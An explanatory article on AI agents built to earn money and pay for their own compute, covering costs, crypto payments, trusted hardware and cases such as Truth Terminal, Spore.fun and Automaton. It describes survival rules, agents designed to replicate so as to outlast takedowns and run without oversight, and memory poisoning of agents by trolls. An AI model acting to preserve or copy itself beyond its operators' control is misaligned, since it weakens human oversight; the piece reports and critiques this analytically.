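# Software agents built to earn money and pay for their own compute

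## What a self-funding agent is and how it pays its bills

A self-funding agent is an AI agent whose own income covers the cost of running it. It sells a product or service over the internet, takes payment into an account it can draw on, and spends the money on the computing it runs on. Between 2024 and 2026 developers built a number of agents with this aim, mostly using cryptocurrency, and most fell short of it. Some builders also set a rule that they would switch off an agent that ran out of money.

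Whoever pays for a program's computing ordinarily has control over it, because they can end the program by stopping payment. Qu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that an agent able to earn money and buy computing with it would not depend on anyone else to pay, and could keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared. They consider such agents possible in the near term, but concede that no complete example existed when they wrote.

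### Why every step costs money

A large language model takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary programs that search the web, run code or send a payment. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In each turn of the loop, a controlling program sends the model the goal, a list of the tools and the full record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the name of a tool to use, and the program runs that tool and adds the result to the record for the next turn.

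The company that runs the model charges for each of these calls, and builders usually worry about this inference cost first. The company charges by the text token, a fragment of a word (unrelated to cryptocurrency tokens). According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the late-2026 price list for the Claude models, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million text tokens read and $20 per million written. A step that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 therefore costs 5 cents, 4 for reading and 1 for writing. The much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 would do the same step for about an eighth of a cent, if it is capable of it.

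Tools add to the bill. Each web search costs a cent. Reading an average web page of about 2,500 text tokens costs another cent on Opus 5.5, while a research paper of 125,000 tokens costs 50 cents. The paper stays in the agent's record, so the agent pays to read it again at the next step unless the program trims the record. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the usual reading price for repeated text on Opus 5.5, but the stored copy expires after five minutes. An agent that wakes every half hour has to buy the more expensive one-hour storage to get any discount.

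The loop also has to run on a computer. Most builders rent a server from a cloud company, which charges for it whether or not the agent does anything useful.

### How software receives and spends money

Banks open accounts for people and companies with verified identities, so a program can't open one in its own name. It can instead use a cryptocurrency wallet, an account controlled by any person or program that holds its secret key. To move money, the holder signs a transfer with the key. The computers that keep the shared ledger (the blockchain) check the signature but not the identity of the signer.

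The documentation for Base, a blockchain launched by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, warns against having the model generate a key and remember it. The key would then sit in the agent's text record, where logs or intermediary software could leak it, and anyone who gets the key can take all the agent's money. Base recommends a wallet service, which keeps the key on separate machines and signs transfers at the agent's request. This is sensible, but the agent then depends on a company to move its money. Coinbase's own agent wallet, for instance, uses one-time codes sent to an email account for login, so anyone who can read that inbox can presumably get in as well. Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain's rules. That point applies most strongly when the agent's program holds its own key, and much less when a company holds it.

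An agent's wallet can hold different kinds of tokens, which are tradable units of cryptocurrency. The tokens that matter most in the history of these agents are memecoins, whose price depends on attention and can collapse in a day. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a national currency. The best known, USDC, follows the US dollar, so an agent with bills in dollars can budget more reliably with USDC than with memecoins.

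Many recent agents pay and charge through x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. It takes its name from a long-neglected web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". Cloudflare's *x402*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company, sets out the exchange:

1. The agent asks a server for something, say a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay.
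3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain.
5. The server sends the forecast and a confirmation.

The buyer needs only a wallet, not an account, password or subscription. An agent can also sell services this way, collecting its income by running its own server and charging whoever calls it.

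Most sellers leave the fourth step to a facilitator, a company that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain without holding the money. According to Coinbase's *How it works*, USDC is the most common means of payment, and a seller can charge a fixed price, charge for actual use up to a limit, or settle many small payments together. Coinbase runs a facilitator that settles the first 1,000 transactions a month free and charges a tenth of a cent for each one after that. It also declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses, so sellers who use it give Coinbase some control over who can pay them. Payments are small because each purchase is small. Cloudflare's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* gives "a few cents per web search" as an example of what agents might pay.

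The x402 protocol now has backers outside the cryptocurrency industry. Coinbase handed it over to a foundation that had 40 members as of July, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, and that plans to support cards as well as stablecoins (Linux Foundation, 2026). Circle, the company that issues USDC, says x402 only negotiates a payment and leaves the method open. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) counted at least two competing standards in April.

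An agent still has to find suppliers that will take its money. Qu and colleagues point to OpenRouter, which gives access to many language models and accepts cryptocurrency, and to a growing number of cloud companies that accept cryptocurrency as payment for servers.

### The landlord's problem

An agent that rents a server risks theft, because the server's owner can normally read its memory and, if the agent's key is there, empty the wallet. According to the Bitcoin Wiki's discussion of such agents, the cryptographer Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can prevent this by scrambling the program so that it can sign transfers while hiding its key.

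Builders have instead turned to trusted execution environments (TEEs), sealed parts of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* describes an early version. A new agent starts on the rented machine with no money. Its code enters the sealed area and creates a key, which the processor encrypts so that only the same code in the same hardware state can use it. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code that made the key. Whoever is funding the agent checks the attestation before sending the first coins, to confirm that the money is going to the program and not to an impostor.

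The seal also keeps the builder out, if the builder has left no way in. Without it, outsiders have only the builder's word that nobody is moving the agent's money by hand. But a TEE protects only the key. The machine's owner can still turn it off, and someone who tampers with the chip may get the key out, which is why the wiki's article recommends the method for sums that are "not extremely large".

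### Who pays when the agent earns nothing

An agent can have a wallet without being self-funding. Suppose a company gives an agent $100 in USDC to buy market data. The agent spends money all day, perhaps with no human approving the purchases, but the company is its sponsor, the person or organisation that pays an agent's bills when the agent does not. When the $100 is gone, the company decides whether to top up the wallet or end the project, and the agent has no earnings that could affect the decision.

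Suppose the agent resells its analysis for a few cents a report. The income may cover its costs in a good month, but when it falls short, the company pays the difference and the agent runs as before. Many agents that people describe as "earning their own living" work this way.

A builder may adopt a survival rule, which permanently shuts the agent down once it runs out of money or misses a financial target. An agent under this rule isn't necessarily earning money, since it can run for weeks on its starting balance without a sale. Agents that comfortably cover their costs may also operate without a survival rule.

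Survival pressure is the effect on an agent's behaviour of being under a survival rule, or of being told that it is. A language model works from the text it is given, so the rule probably can't influence the model's next step unless it appears in that text, either directly or through a shrinking balance. A researcher who falsely tells a model that it faces shutdown may well see an effect.

### The break-even condition

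Qu and colleagues state the condition for self-funding as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_op, where C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value, or average over the possible outcomes. C_op is the total operating cost over the same period, made up of inference (C_inf), external tools and paid services (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), cryptocurrency transaction fees (C_tx), and failed attempts that the agent has to repeat (C_retry). The categories overlap a little, since a failed model call could fall under both C_inf and C_retry, so each expense must be counted only once.

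A hypothetical agent starts with $50. It calls a model every half hour, or 48 times a day, at 5 cents a call. That costs $2.40 a day, and its server costs another 60 cents, so with no sales it loses $3 a day. Its runway, the time until its balance runs out at that rate, is 50 ÷ 3, or about 17 days. If it sells a small data service over x402 at one cent a call, it must sell 300 calls a day to break even. Selling 100 a day would cut the loss to $2 a day and extend the runway to 25 days.

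The example leaves out three of the five costs (transaction fees, retries and tools), and each raises the number of calls needed to break even. At Coinbase's facilitator prices, with each sale settled separately, that number rises to about 330 a day. If one model call in ten also fails and has to be repeated, it rises to about 356. Adding 48 web searches a day, at a cent each, brings it to about 410. Settling payments in batches would remove most of the transaction fees.

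Two assumptions matter far more than the fees. The first is that ordinary code, which costs almost nothing to run, answers the customers. If each one-cent sale needed a five-cent call to the model, the agent would lose four cents on every sale. The second is the choice of model. On Haiku 5.5, the same 48 calls would cost about 6 cents a day instead of $2.40. The runway would then be 76 days and the target 66 sales, but the cheaper model might not be able to find and keep the customers.

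An agent that meets the condition can still run out of money. Expected revenue is an average, so a bad fortnight can empty the wallet even in a year that would have broken even overall. If an agent exactly breaks even on average, and its gains and losses vary independently from day to day, it will eventually hit zero whatever its starting balance, just as a gambler with limited money eventually goes broke in a fair game against an opponent with unlimited money. This is why an agent needs the reserves that Qu and colleagues recommend. The condition also leaves out the builder's labour, so an agent can meet it while depending on someone's unpaid repairs, which are effectively a subsidy.

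Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that agents will seldom earn enough by arguing that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow line of work, or some of the time. This is a fair point, but an agent that earns intermittently still has to pay for its idle periods or shut down during them, and if it shuts down, something outside it has to start it again.

### From sponsored tool to self-sovereign agent

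Covering costs is one stage in a longer progression. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that pays its own way, works without human oversight, can move or copy itself between machines, and can adapt its own methods. They arrange the route to it in four levels:

- **Level 1, tool-assisted.** The agent can carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the means of payment. Ending the process or cancelling its credentials stops it.
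- **Level 2, economically self-sustained.** The agent controls funds and meets the break-even condition. It still lives on one host or depends on one account, and shutting that down disables it however much money it has.
- **Level 3, replication-persistent.** The agent can rent new machines and copy its code, memory and keys to them, so that it outlasts takedowns if new copies appear faster than others can remove them.
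- **Level 4, fully self-sovereign.** The agent can also revise its strategies, tools and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones, and so keep going when platforms or markets change.

Even at the top level, the agents that Qu and colleagues analyse keep the goal their developer set, such as steady revenue. The analysis leaves out agents that rewrite their own goals because that problem is not yet well understood. The developer can still profit from the agents. Copies might keep separate wallets, share one with the developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax on their surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

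The ladder helps classify a system, but systems can reach its rungs out of order. An agent can copy itself or rewrite its code on a sponsor's money without ever having sold anything. When Qu and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026, most agents that held their own wallets depended on a single source of income, usually issuing a memecoin.

### Proposals before language models

The idea is older than Bitcoin. In *autonomous agents*, a January 1998 message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, the cryptographer Adam Back (1998) proposed a market where programs would rent their own processor time, bandwidth and disk space. These agents "must fund their own distribution", and could send their profits to their operators or use them to spread. Back warned that an agent might fund itself by breaking into computers and sending the documents it found to its operator. He also thought it unclear who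 would be liable if the owners of the machines could not inspect everything that ran on them.

Back's scheme lacked money that a program could hold, which Bitcoin supplied in 2009. The Bitcoin Wiki traces the first description of agents that use Bitcoin to a 2011 forum post by a user named julz. In *StorJ*, Gregory Maxwell (2011) developed the idea as a file store. Customers would pay in bitcoin for each day of storage and each download, the revenue would pay for hosting, and any surplus would pay for a copy of the program at another hosting company. StorJ could not find new hosts for itself without "sufficiently powerful AI", so it would invite people to bid. The winner would supply the starting money and a script for setting up on a new host. The parent program would test the new copy, send it customers and take a share of the profits. It would terminate a copy that failed to pay, and would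 give a successful copy control of itself once the investor had been repaid with interest.

In the wiki's version, a copy that cannot break even runs down its balance until the hosting company deletes the account, and the agent with it. Builders therefore don't have to write a rule to decide which copies survive.

Two years later, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2013) approached the subject from company law in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, describing a corporation as a group of people working under a set of rules. His sequel, *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013), turned to networks of programs with "the capacity to think, and the capacity to maintain capital". He later co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain that can record payments and run programs known as smart contracts.

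A small version of the idea eventually ran on Ethereum. In *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024) describe a system they wrote and tested in 2022. Each agent is a smart contract that draws a branching, tree-like picture from a short digital genome and offers it for sale as an NFT, a unique digital certificate. Buyers pay in Ether, Ethereum's currency. A contract that has collected enough Ether copies itself with a mutated genome, so popular designs leave more offspring. The trial produced 225 agents, but it ran on Rinkeby, a test network whose Ether has no market value, so it did not show whether anyone would pay real money for the pictures. The agents also could not act unprompted, because a smart contract runs only when someone outside calls it. Masumori and colleagues therefore had each contract pay its callers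 more than the call cost them.

StorJ would have bought its know-how from people, and the Ethereum contracts could sell only the pictures their genomes produced. Spore.fun in 2024 and Automaton in 2026 used a language model to earn money.

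## Agents that lived on token sales, 2024 to 2025

The first language-model agents to get a lot of money got it from memecoins. Issuing a token requires no product and very little work. An agent with a following doesn't even have to issue its own, because people who launch tokens will send it some in the hope of a mention. The evidence about these agents consists of case reports from journalists, the agents' builders, and a few academic papers. These reports can show that something happened once, and sometimes how, but not how often agents succeed, because reporters wrote about the ones that got rich. Much of the detail also comes from people who built the agents or held the tokens.

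### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal grew out of an experiment by Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in Wellington, New Zealand. In 2024 he set up a website called Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talked to each other endlessly. In one conversation they invented a mock religion based on Goatse, an obscene image that pranksters had passed around since 1999. Ayrey then created Truth Terminal by training a version of Meta's Llama model on his own chats with Claude. Blake Dodge reported in the online publication Pirate Wires that a coding error filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request, and that the bot came out far cruder than Ayrey had intended. Ayrey gave the bot an account on the social network X, where it had nearly 250,000 followers by October 2025.

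The bot never ran on its own. Walker (2025) reports in *An AI became a crypto millionaire* that a program lets it read its feed and draft replies, but it can't post without Ayrey's approval. If a draft is bad enough, such as an incitement to riot, Ayrey has the model write alternatives. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described choosing among branches of the model's output and following the ones that seemed new. Outsiders can't check how much this shaped the result. The approval step clearly helped protect the bot's funds, which strangers kept trying to trick it into transferring. The philosopher Lazar (2024) points out in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that their messages were futile because the bot could act only through Ayrey.

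In July 2024 the bot talked on X with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It asked for money for a processor, further tuning, "financial security" and a token of appreciation for its creator. It shared a bitcoin address, and Andreessen sent $50,000. According to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, Ayrey had created the wallet, and Andreessen called the payment an unconditional research grant to the bot and its creator.

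The much larger sums came from a token called GOAT, short for Goatseus Maximus, which Truth Terminal did not create, although some accounts say it did. On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to the new coin. Ayrey said within days that someone else had made it and that the bot had then endorsed it. He had reasons to deny involvement, since promoting a token can bring legal duties, but Lazar also attributes GOAT to an unknown person, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, refer to "an anonymous developer". Lazar adds that Ayrey had talked in August of doing something similar, which may explain some of the suspicion of him but is not evidence that he created GOAT. Many readers concluded that an AI had launched its own currency after a viral post on X that October said the bot had "spawned" the coin. *Spore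 in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a study of a later project, also states that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself.

Before the bot responded to the coin, Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin. It endorsed the coin every time, so he approved the post. GOAT was worth about $300 million in total within a week and more than $1 billion a month later. People also sent the bot about 1.93 million GOAT, which were worth more than $1 million on 20 October, when the price touched 52 cents. The price then plunged because someone took a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts as proof that a human was writing them. Buyers evidently valued the coin at least partly because they believed an AI was the author.

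Imitators launched thousands of other memecoins in the bot's honour and donated some of each to its wallet, hoping that the publicity would raise the price. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reports that people found a line in the bot's logs about wanting half the supply of a new token, so they created the token and sent the bot half. That share was soon worth over $7 million on paper. Walker puts the peak value of the bot's holdings at $66 million in one place and about $50 million in another. Much of this was probably impossible to spend. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, counted more than 500 donated tokens, together worth $43 million, and warned that selling them would nearly destroy the projects behind them.

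Ayrey held this money himself at first. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said he managed the bot's wallet, would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them, and would move the wallet to a trust or something similar. He also had 1.25 million GOAT of his own, which he said other people had given him. In January 2025 he set up a foundation whose human custodians enter into contracts on behalf of the bot, which itself owned nothing. This is apparently the body that Walker calls the Truth Collective and describes as a planned non-profit that would own the wallets and intellectual property until the law lets an AI own property. Kevin Munger, a political scientist whom Walker interviewed, sees the project as a preview of tools that "convince people to send their owners money".

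It is less clear whether any of the money paid for running the bot. The closest evidence is a private sale of the bot's holding in Fartcoin, another memecoin its posts had inspired. Ayrey required the buyer to hold the tokens responsibly, according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*. The foundation's purposes include legal and development support for the bot, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, so some of the proceeds may have paid for its upkeep. But Walker gives no running costs, and reports that two venture capital firms and an individual investor fund Ayrey's research lab.

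The bot could surely have paid for its own computing. If it cost $3 a day to run, like an agent that calls a large model every half hour, Andreessen's $50,000 grant alone would have lasted about 45 years, and at twenty times that cost it would have lasted more than two. But Ayrey had run the bot before anyone gave it money, and no rule required it to pay for itself to stay running. He could have kept it going without any money in its wallet, and Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* pointed out during the GOAT craze that he could also shut it down no matter how much it held.

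### What the TEE proved about tee_hee_he

Truth Terminal's followers had only Ayrey's word that the model wrote its posts. The AI company Nous Research and members of the blockchain research group Flashbots built an agent called tee_hee_he. They ran it in a trusted execution environment (TEE) to show that an agent's builders could prove they weren't secretly operating its account.

Giving the program sole control of a wallet was easy, because it could create an Ethereum key inside the TEE and never release it. An X account was harder, because anyone who controls the linked email address or phone number can reset the password. The builders therefore gave the program the login for an email account with no recovery options. The program checked that there were none and changed the password to one it had generated itself. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, linked the account to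 the new email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. The processor signed an attestation that included the X account's name. The program could produce this attestation only after it had taken control of the account. From then on, the program posted every half hour.

Anyone could compare the attestation with the published code and confirm that only this code had the password. The proof covered little else. The language model ran elsewhere, and the builders trusted OpenRouter to pass on its replies unaltered. The builders had also written the agent's code and could unplug the machine. After seven days, the program printed the X account's credentials to a log so that the builders could recover the account. The program's exclusive control therefore lasted a week, unless someone handed the account to a new TEE.

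Hu and Rong credit tee_hee_he with "economic self-sustainability", but its builders' account doesn't support this. The builders describe no income or survival rule and declare that the agent has no connection with any token. Outsiders could trust that the agent controlled its wallet, but it had a sponsor that presumably paid for everything.

### The rules of Spore.fun

Spore.fun combined funding from token sales with sealed hardware and added a survival rule. Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala Network, which rents out TEE computing, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Under their commandments, which 0xjs reproduces in an article for cryptocurrency readers, only AI may create AI, an AI must create its own wealth, and an AI that fails must self-destruct.

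Each agent was a language-model program built with ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit that supplies memory and planning. When it launched, it issued a memecoin through Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain, and then promoted the coin on X. Money from the token's treasury covered Phala's fees for the TEE in which the agent ran. Because Phala collected these fees and had also written the survival rule, it had a commercial interest in keeping agents running and increasing their number.

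An agent passed the test when its fully diluted valuation, the current price of one token multiplied by the total number of tokens, reached $500,000. The founding agent had issued a billion tokens, so it met the target once a token traded at a twentieth of a cent. An agent doesn't receive its valuation as money and may have far less to spend.

A successful agent could reproduce. Its program copied its "genome", a file of settings such as posting frequency and prompt wording, changed some settings at random, and started one or more offspring with the new version. An agent that missed the target by its deadline (Hu and Rong give 14 days as an example) was supposed to send any remaining money to a common treasury and destroy itself.

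*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) gives a somewhat different account of the rules in the project's first days. A successful agent had two children, and holders of its token voted on their traits. An agent died if its valuation fell below a set level, and its assets went back to its parent. An agent therefore had to stay above that level for as long as it ran, whereas in Hu and Rong's version it had to reach the target only once. The difference would matter a good deal for the founder, whose token lost nearly all its value.

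### Thirteen offspring and one survivor

Hu and Rong studied the project's first months using 17,214 posts that the founding agent made on X between January and April 2025, 16,268 of them replies to other accounts. They also traced token launches, prices and transfers on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. These methods are better for reconstructing events than for identifying their causes. All the posts came from the one agent that survived, the family tree came from a fan wiki, and several explanations for what went wrong came from the developers.

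The founder had 13 descendants: Adam and Eve in the second generation, six agents in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the founder was still running, with a token valuation of $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet. Hu and Rong don't say how many of the 13 stopped because they missed the deadline, how many ran out of money and how many the developers switched off.

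Hu and Rong report that the self-funding worked as designed, with fees going straight from the treasury to Phala. The founder still had a six-figure balance after almost five months, which makes it the best candidate from this period for an agent that covered its own costs. But this isn't proven, because Hu and Rong don't report its income or computing costs. They also don't say how much of the balance was in its own token, which would have lost value if the agent had tried to sell much of it.

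Selling tokens is also different from earning an income. A token launch is a bit like a company selling shares, in that most of the money arrives early and the agent then uses it to cover its costs. To break even month after month, the agent would have to keep finding new buyers for the same coin or launch more coins.

### Snipers and the developers' patches

Snipers nearly stopped Spore.fun's agents from breeding at the start. These traders, who often use bots, buy a new token at its lowest price and sell it to later buyers. Pump.fun prices a new token on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with each purchase, so the earliest buyers pay the least. Spore.fun was an easy target because its wallets were visible on the blockchain. Snipers watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought the cheap supply in the same block, the batch of transactions in which the token first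 appeared. This shut out ordinary buyers, and the new agent lost the trading it depended on.

The first launches had no defence, and the snipers wiped them out. Hu and Rong call this round "Generation 1", presumably meaning the first attempts at offspring, since the founder survived. The developers hastily wrote a patch that spread the money across seven candidate launches and kept the token that the snipers had touched least. This penalised legitimate users, who complained of a "pre-announced rug". The phrase comes from "rug pull", a scam in which a token's creators abandon it and keep the buyers' money.

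For the third round, the developers made the launches harder to predict. An agent created candidate tokens one after another and watched who bought them. It abandoned any token whose early purchases looked suspicious and published a token's address only when the purchases looked genuine. The whole contest took about three months.

Hu and Rong compare it to the arms races between predators and prey, and describe the new launch methods as an evolutionary adaptation. The comparison fits the snipers, because many traders were competing for the same profit. It fits the agents less well, because their developers saw the problem and rewrote the code. The defence didn't emerge from random changes to the agents' settings, with the better-defended agents leaving more offspring.

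### Poisoned memory, and the split between Adam and Eve

Strangers could also interfere through the agents' memory. Each agent stored every mention and reply it received, and these influenced what it wrote later. Trolls discovered that an agent would start repeating an insult if they sent it often enough. The TEE didn't prevent this, because it stops outsiders from altering the program but doesn't block messages the program is designed to accept. The result here was only embarrassing, but an agent that used the same memory to decide where to send money could lose its funds.

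Hu and Rong also use memory to explain why Adam and Eve, which started with identical code, came to disagree. After about two weeks, a developer proposed adding "community DNA", meaning traits suggested by people, to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its bloodline, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong responded by setting a different policy for each agent's descendants. Adam's would launch on Pump.fun with no protection from snipers, and were expected mostly to die, with a few doing extremely well. Eve's would accept proposals from people, cap how much any one person could contribute, and reserve fixed shares of the treasury for trading, operating costs and a payment to the parent.

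Hu and Rong say that neither agent made a conscious decision, but they take the split as evidence that experience alone can send identical agents down different paths. One pair of agents is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same memories can give opposite answers to the same question. To separate the effect of experience from that of chance, someone would have to ask each agent the question many times, then swap their memories and ask again. Tong made the split last by turning two posts into separate sets of rules.

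### A survival rule with exceptions

Spore.fun's developers rescued the launches twice, wrote the policies for the two family lines, and kept a kill switch that could shut down any agent, although Phala advertises the system as one in which agents "evolve without human intervention". X could also suspend automated accounts. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the developers' patches were crucial to the later generations, and ask whether agents that need so much protection are really evolving in the wild.

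The rescues also limit what can be learned from the project about survival pressure. Failure was supposed to be final under the survival rule, but when the first launches failed, the developers changed the conditions and tried again, so the rule was never fully applied. They had good reason to step in, since hardly any agents would otherwise have been left to study. But there is no record of what would have happened to the agents without help, and Hu and Rong don't report whether any of them behaved differently as a deadline approached.

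Stricter enforcement is technically possible. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, describes a very small neural network that needs the Solana blockchain's approval for every step. The blockchain charges the agent a fixed amount per step and rejects the next step if the agent's account is empty. Suzuki ran it for 168 steps on a test network. The agent had no way to earn money, and its operator could still have turned off the computer it ran on.

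### What the token price rewarded

Strict enforcement wouldn't have made Spore.fun a test of useful work, because it measured success by the price of a memecoin. Speculators spent heavily on Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they went on sale, before either agent had had time to achieve anything. One of the developers attributed this to a market that was "so hot". Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced the agents' fortunes more than any trait in their original design. Truth Terminal's history fits this conclusion well. It became rich through a coin that a stranger had made, and temporarily lost much of that wealth because of a typing error.

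The people who bought the coins mostly hoped to resell them for more. Plenty of people enjoyed Truth Terminal's posts, and entertainers also live on attention, but anyone could read the posts for free. An agent in this position can lose its income when the speculators move on, even if it writes as well as ever.

This is roughly what happened to the founder of Spore.fun. Its token peaked at about 8 cents on 1 January 2025, a week after the launch, which implies a valuation of $81 million. By May the valuation had fallen by almost 99%, to the $1.1 million that Hu and Rong recorded. In late November 2026, according to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*, it was about $61,600, an eighth of what an agent needed to reproduce, and less than seven cents' worth of the token traded in a full day. Solana Compass, which tracks tokens on the Solana blockchain, reports that the agent has not posted on X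 since January 2026. It may have run out of money or lost access to its account, or its developers may have switched it off. If it is still running, its funding must come from savings or a sponsor, because hardly anyone is buying its token.

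## Agents that had to sell services, 2026

The founding agent of Spore.fun supported itself through sales of its own token. Two projects that began in early 2026 instead required their agents to earn money by selling something that people or other programs could use. Conway Research's *Automaton* was a free program that anyone could download to run such an agent. The other, a website called build or die, hosted agents for a fee and charged every model call to the agent's balance.

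The builders of both projects sold computing to the agents and supplied most of the evidence about how the agents performed. Conway Research published its code but no financial accounts. The site published spending and sales for some of its agents.

### How an automaton runs

Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced Automaton on 17 February 2026. His launch essay, quoted in The Breakdown's *Thursday links*, described an AI that runs "for as long as it can afford to stay alive". *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) points out that agent wallets, x402 and programs that wake an agent at intervals already existed. Conway connected them and added the rule that an agent keeps running only while it can pay for itself.

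When an automaton first starts, the program creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud, the company's service for renting servers and calling language models, so no person has to open an account. The program then gives the model a "genesis prompt", the starting instruction written by the agent's creator. The model then works in the usual loop, with tools that let it run commands on a Linux machine, register a web domain, put a service online or transfer money. It also keeps a description of itself in a file called SOUL.md, which it revises as it works. Between turns, a second program called the heartbeat checks the balance and runs scheduled tasks.

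The agent has two stores of money, USDC in its wallet and prepaid credit with Conway Cloud. The amount of credit determines which of four survival tiers it is in. In the normal tier it uses one of the best models available. When credit runs low, the program switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops inessential tasks. An agent that failed to find customers with a frontier model must then keep looking with a weaker one. In the critical tier it keeps model calls to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue. When credit reaches zero, it stops. The program includes the balance and current tier in the text the model reads at every turn, so the risk of running out can also influence the model's decisions.

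The rule is a business arrangement, although Conway Research describes it as "not a punishment" but "physics". Conway Cloud sells the computing, so it takes in money when agents spend, whether or not they earn, much as Phala did with Spore.fun. The creator can also rescue an agent by using the program's command for adding funds. When The Breakdown looked at the first automaton's wallet, it held 42.17 USDC, enough for two weeks at the $3 a day in the earlier break-even example.

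### The constitution and the creator

Every automaton carries a constitution of three laws, with the earlier ones taking priority:

1. It must never harm a person, deceive, steal or break into another system, and when it is unsure whether an action would do harm, it must not act.
2. It must earn its existence by honest work that others pay for voluntarily, and must "accept death" before it breaks the first law.
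3. It must not misrepresent itself, but it owes strangers no obedience and should protect its strategy and prompt from manipulation.

The constitution explicitly ranks the first law above survival. This is in some tension with the critical tier, in which the agent should be "seeking any path to revenue". The ranking resolves the conflict only if the model still follows it when its balance is nearly gone. Software can stop an agent from editing the file that contains the laws, but software that recognises a misleading advertisement is much harder to write.

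Wen's team added some mechanical limits. According to Conway Research's *Releases*, the version of 20 February checks every tool call against six categories of rules, blocks commands the agent could use to destroy itself, and protects the constitution, wallet, database and configuration files from changes. It also has spending limits that the owner can adjust. The agent can buy credit in amounts from $5 to $2,500, and the program buys the first $5 automatically. A week later the team added another automatic purchase, which runs when an agent tries to start a copy of itself but has too little credit. Ordinary code makes these automatic purchases without any input from the model.

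The agent may rewrite most of its own program while running. It logs each change, and its creator has the right to inspect all of them. The constitution repeats this right, though it lets the agent keep secrets from strangers. The creator also writes the agent's first instruction, can read its records and can top up its account, so Conway Research's description of the agent as "sovereign" needs some qualification.

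A successful automaton is supposed to copy itself. It rents another server, funds a new wallet, writes a genesis prompt for the child and starts it. The child receives the same constitution and has to cover its own costs. Copying was unreliable at first. According to the release notes for 24 February, a bug returned the parent's balance when the program requested the child's. According to those for 27 February, the program had been requesting a server size that Conway Cloud did not offer, and some copying tools had acted on the parent's machine instead of the child's. At least some attempts at copying must therefore have failed in the days after Wen announced the self-replicating AI.

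### Eighteen thousand registrations

*Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment* (Nancy, 2026), an article for the cryptocurrency outlet PANews, reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch. Wen spoke of thousands. *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of an interview he gave on 19 February, reports that these agents were constantly checking the code-sharing site GitHub for updates. Wen was loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, the agents used it up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

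None of this is evidence that the agents earned money. Checking for updates shows only that a program is running. The drained credit shows that agents wanted servers, but Wen was buying those servers on his own cards, so he may have been subsidizing some of the demand. The summary doesn't make clear how much the agents or their owners repaid him. The smallest credit purchase was $5, so 18,000 paying agents would have brought in at least $90,000. That is hard to reconcile with Wen running out of credit cards, so many of the registered agents probably never bought anything.

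Studies of a wider group of agents make that more likely. Automatons register on the blockchain under ERC-8004, a standard that gives an agent a public identity. According to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, about 95% of some 34,000 agents registered under the standard were inactive. Roughly 60% had been registered in batches, and about 40% belonged to owners with more than 250 agents each. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026), which examined such agents on Ethereum, also found adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". Neither study reports on automatons separately, but both give good reason not to treat the number of registered agents as the number of working ones.

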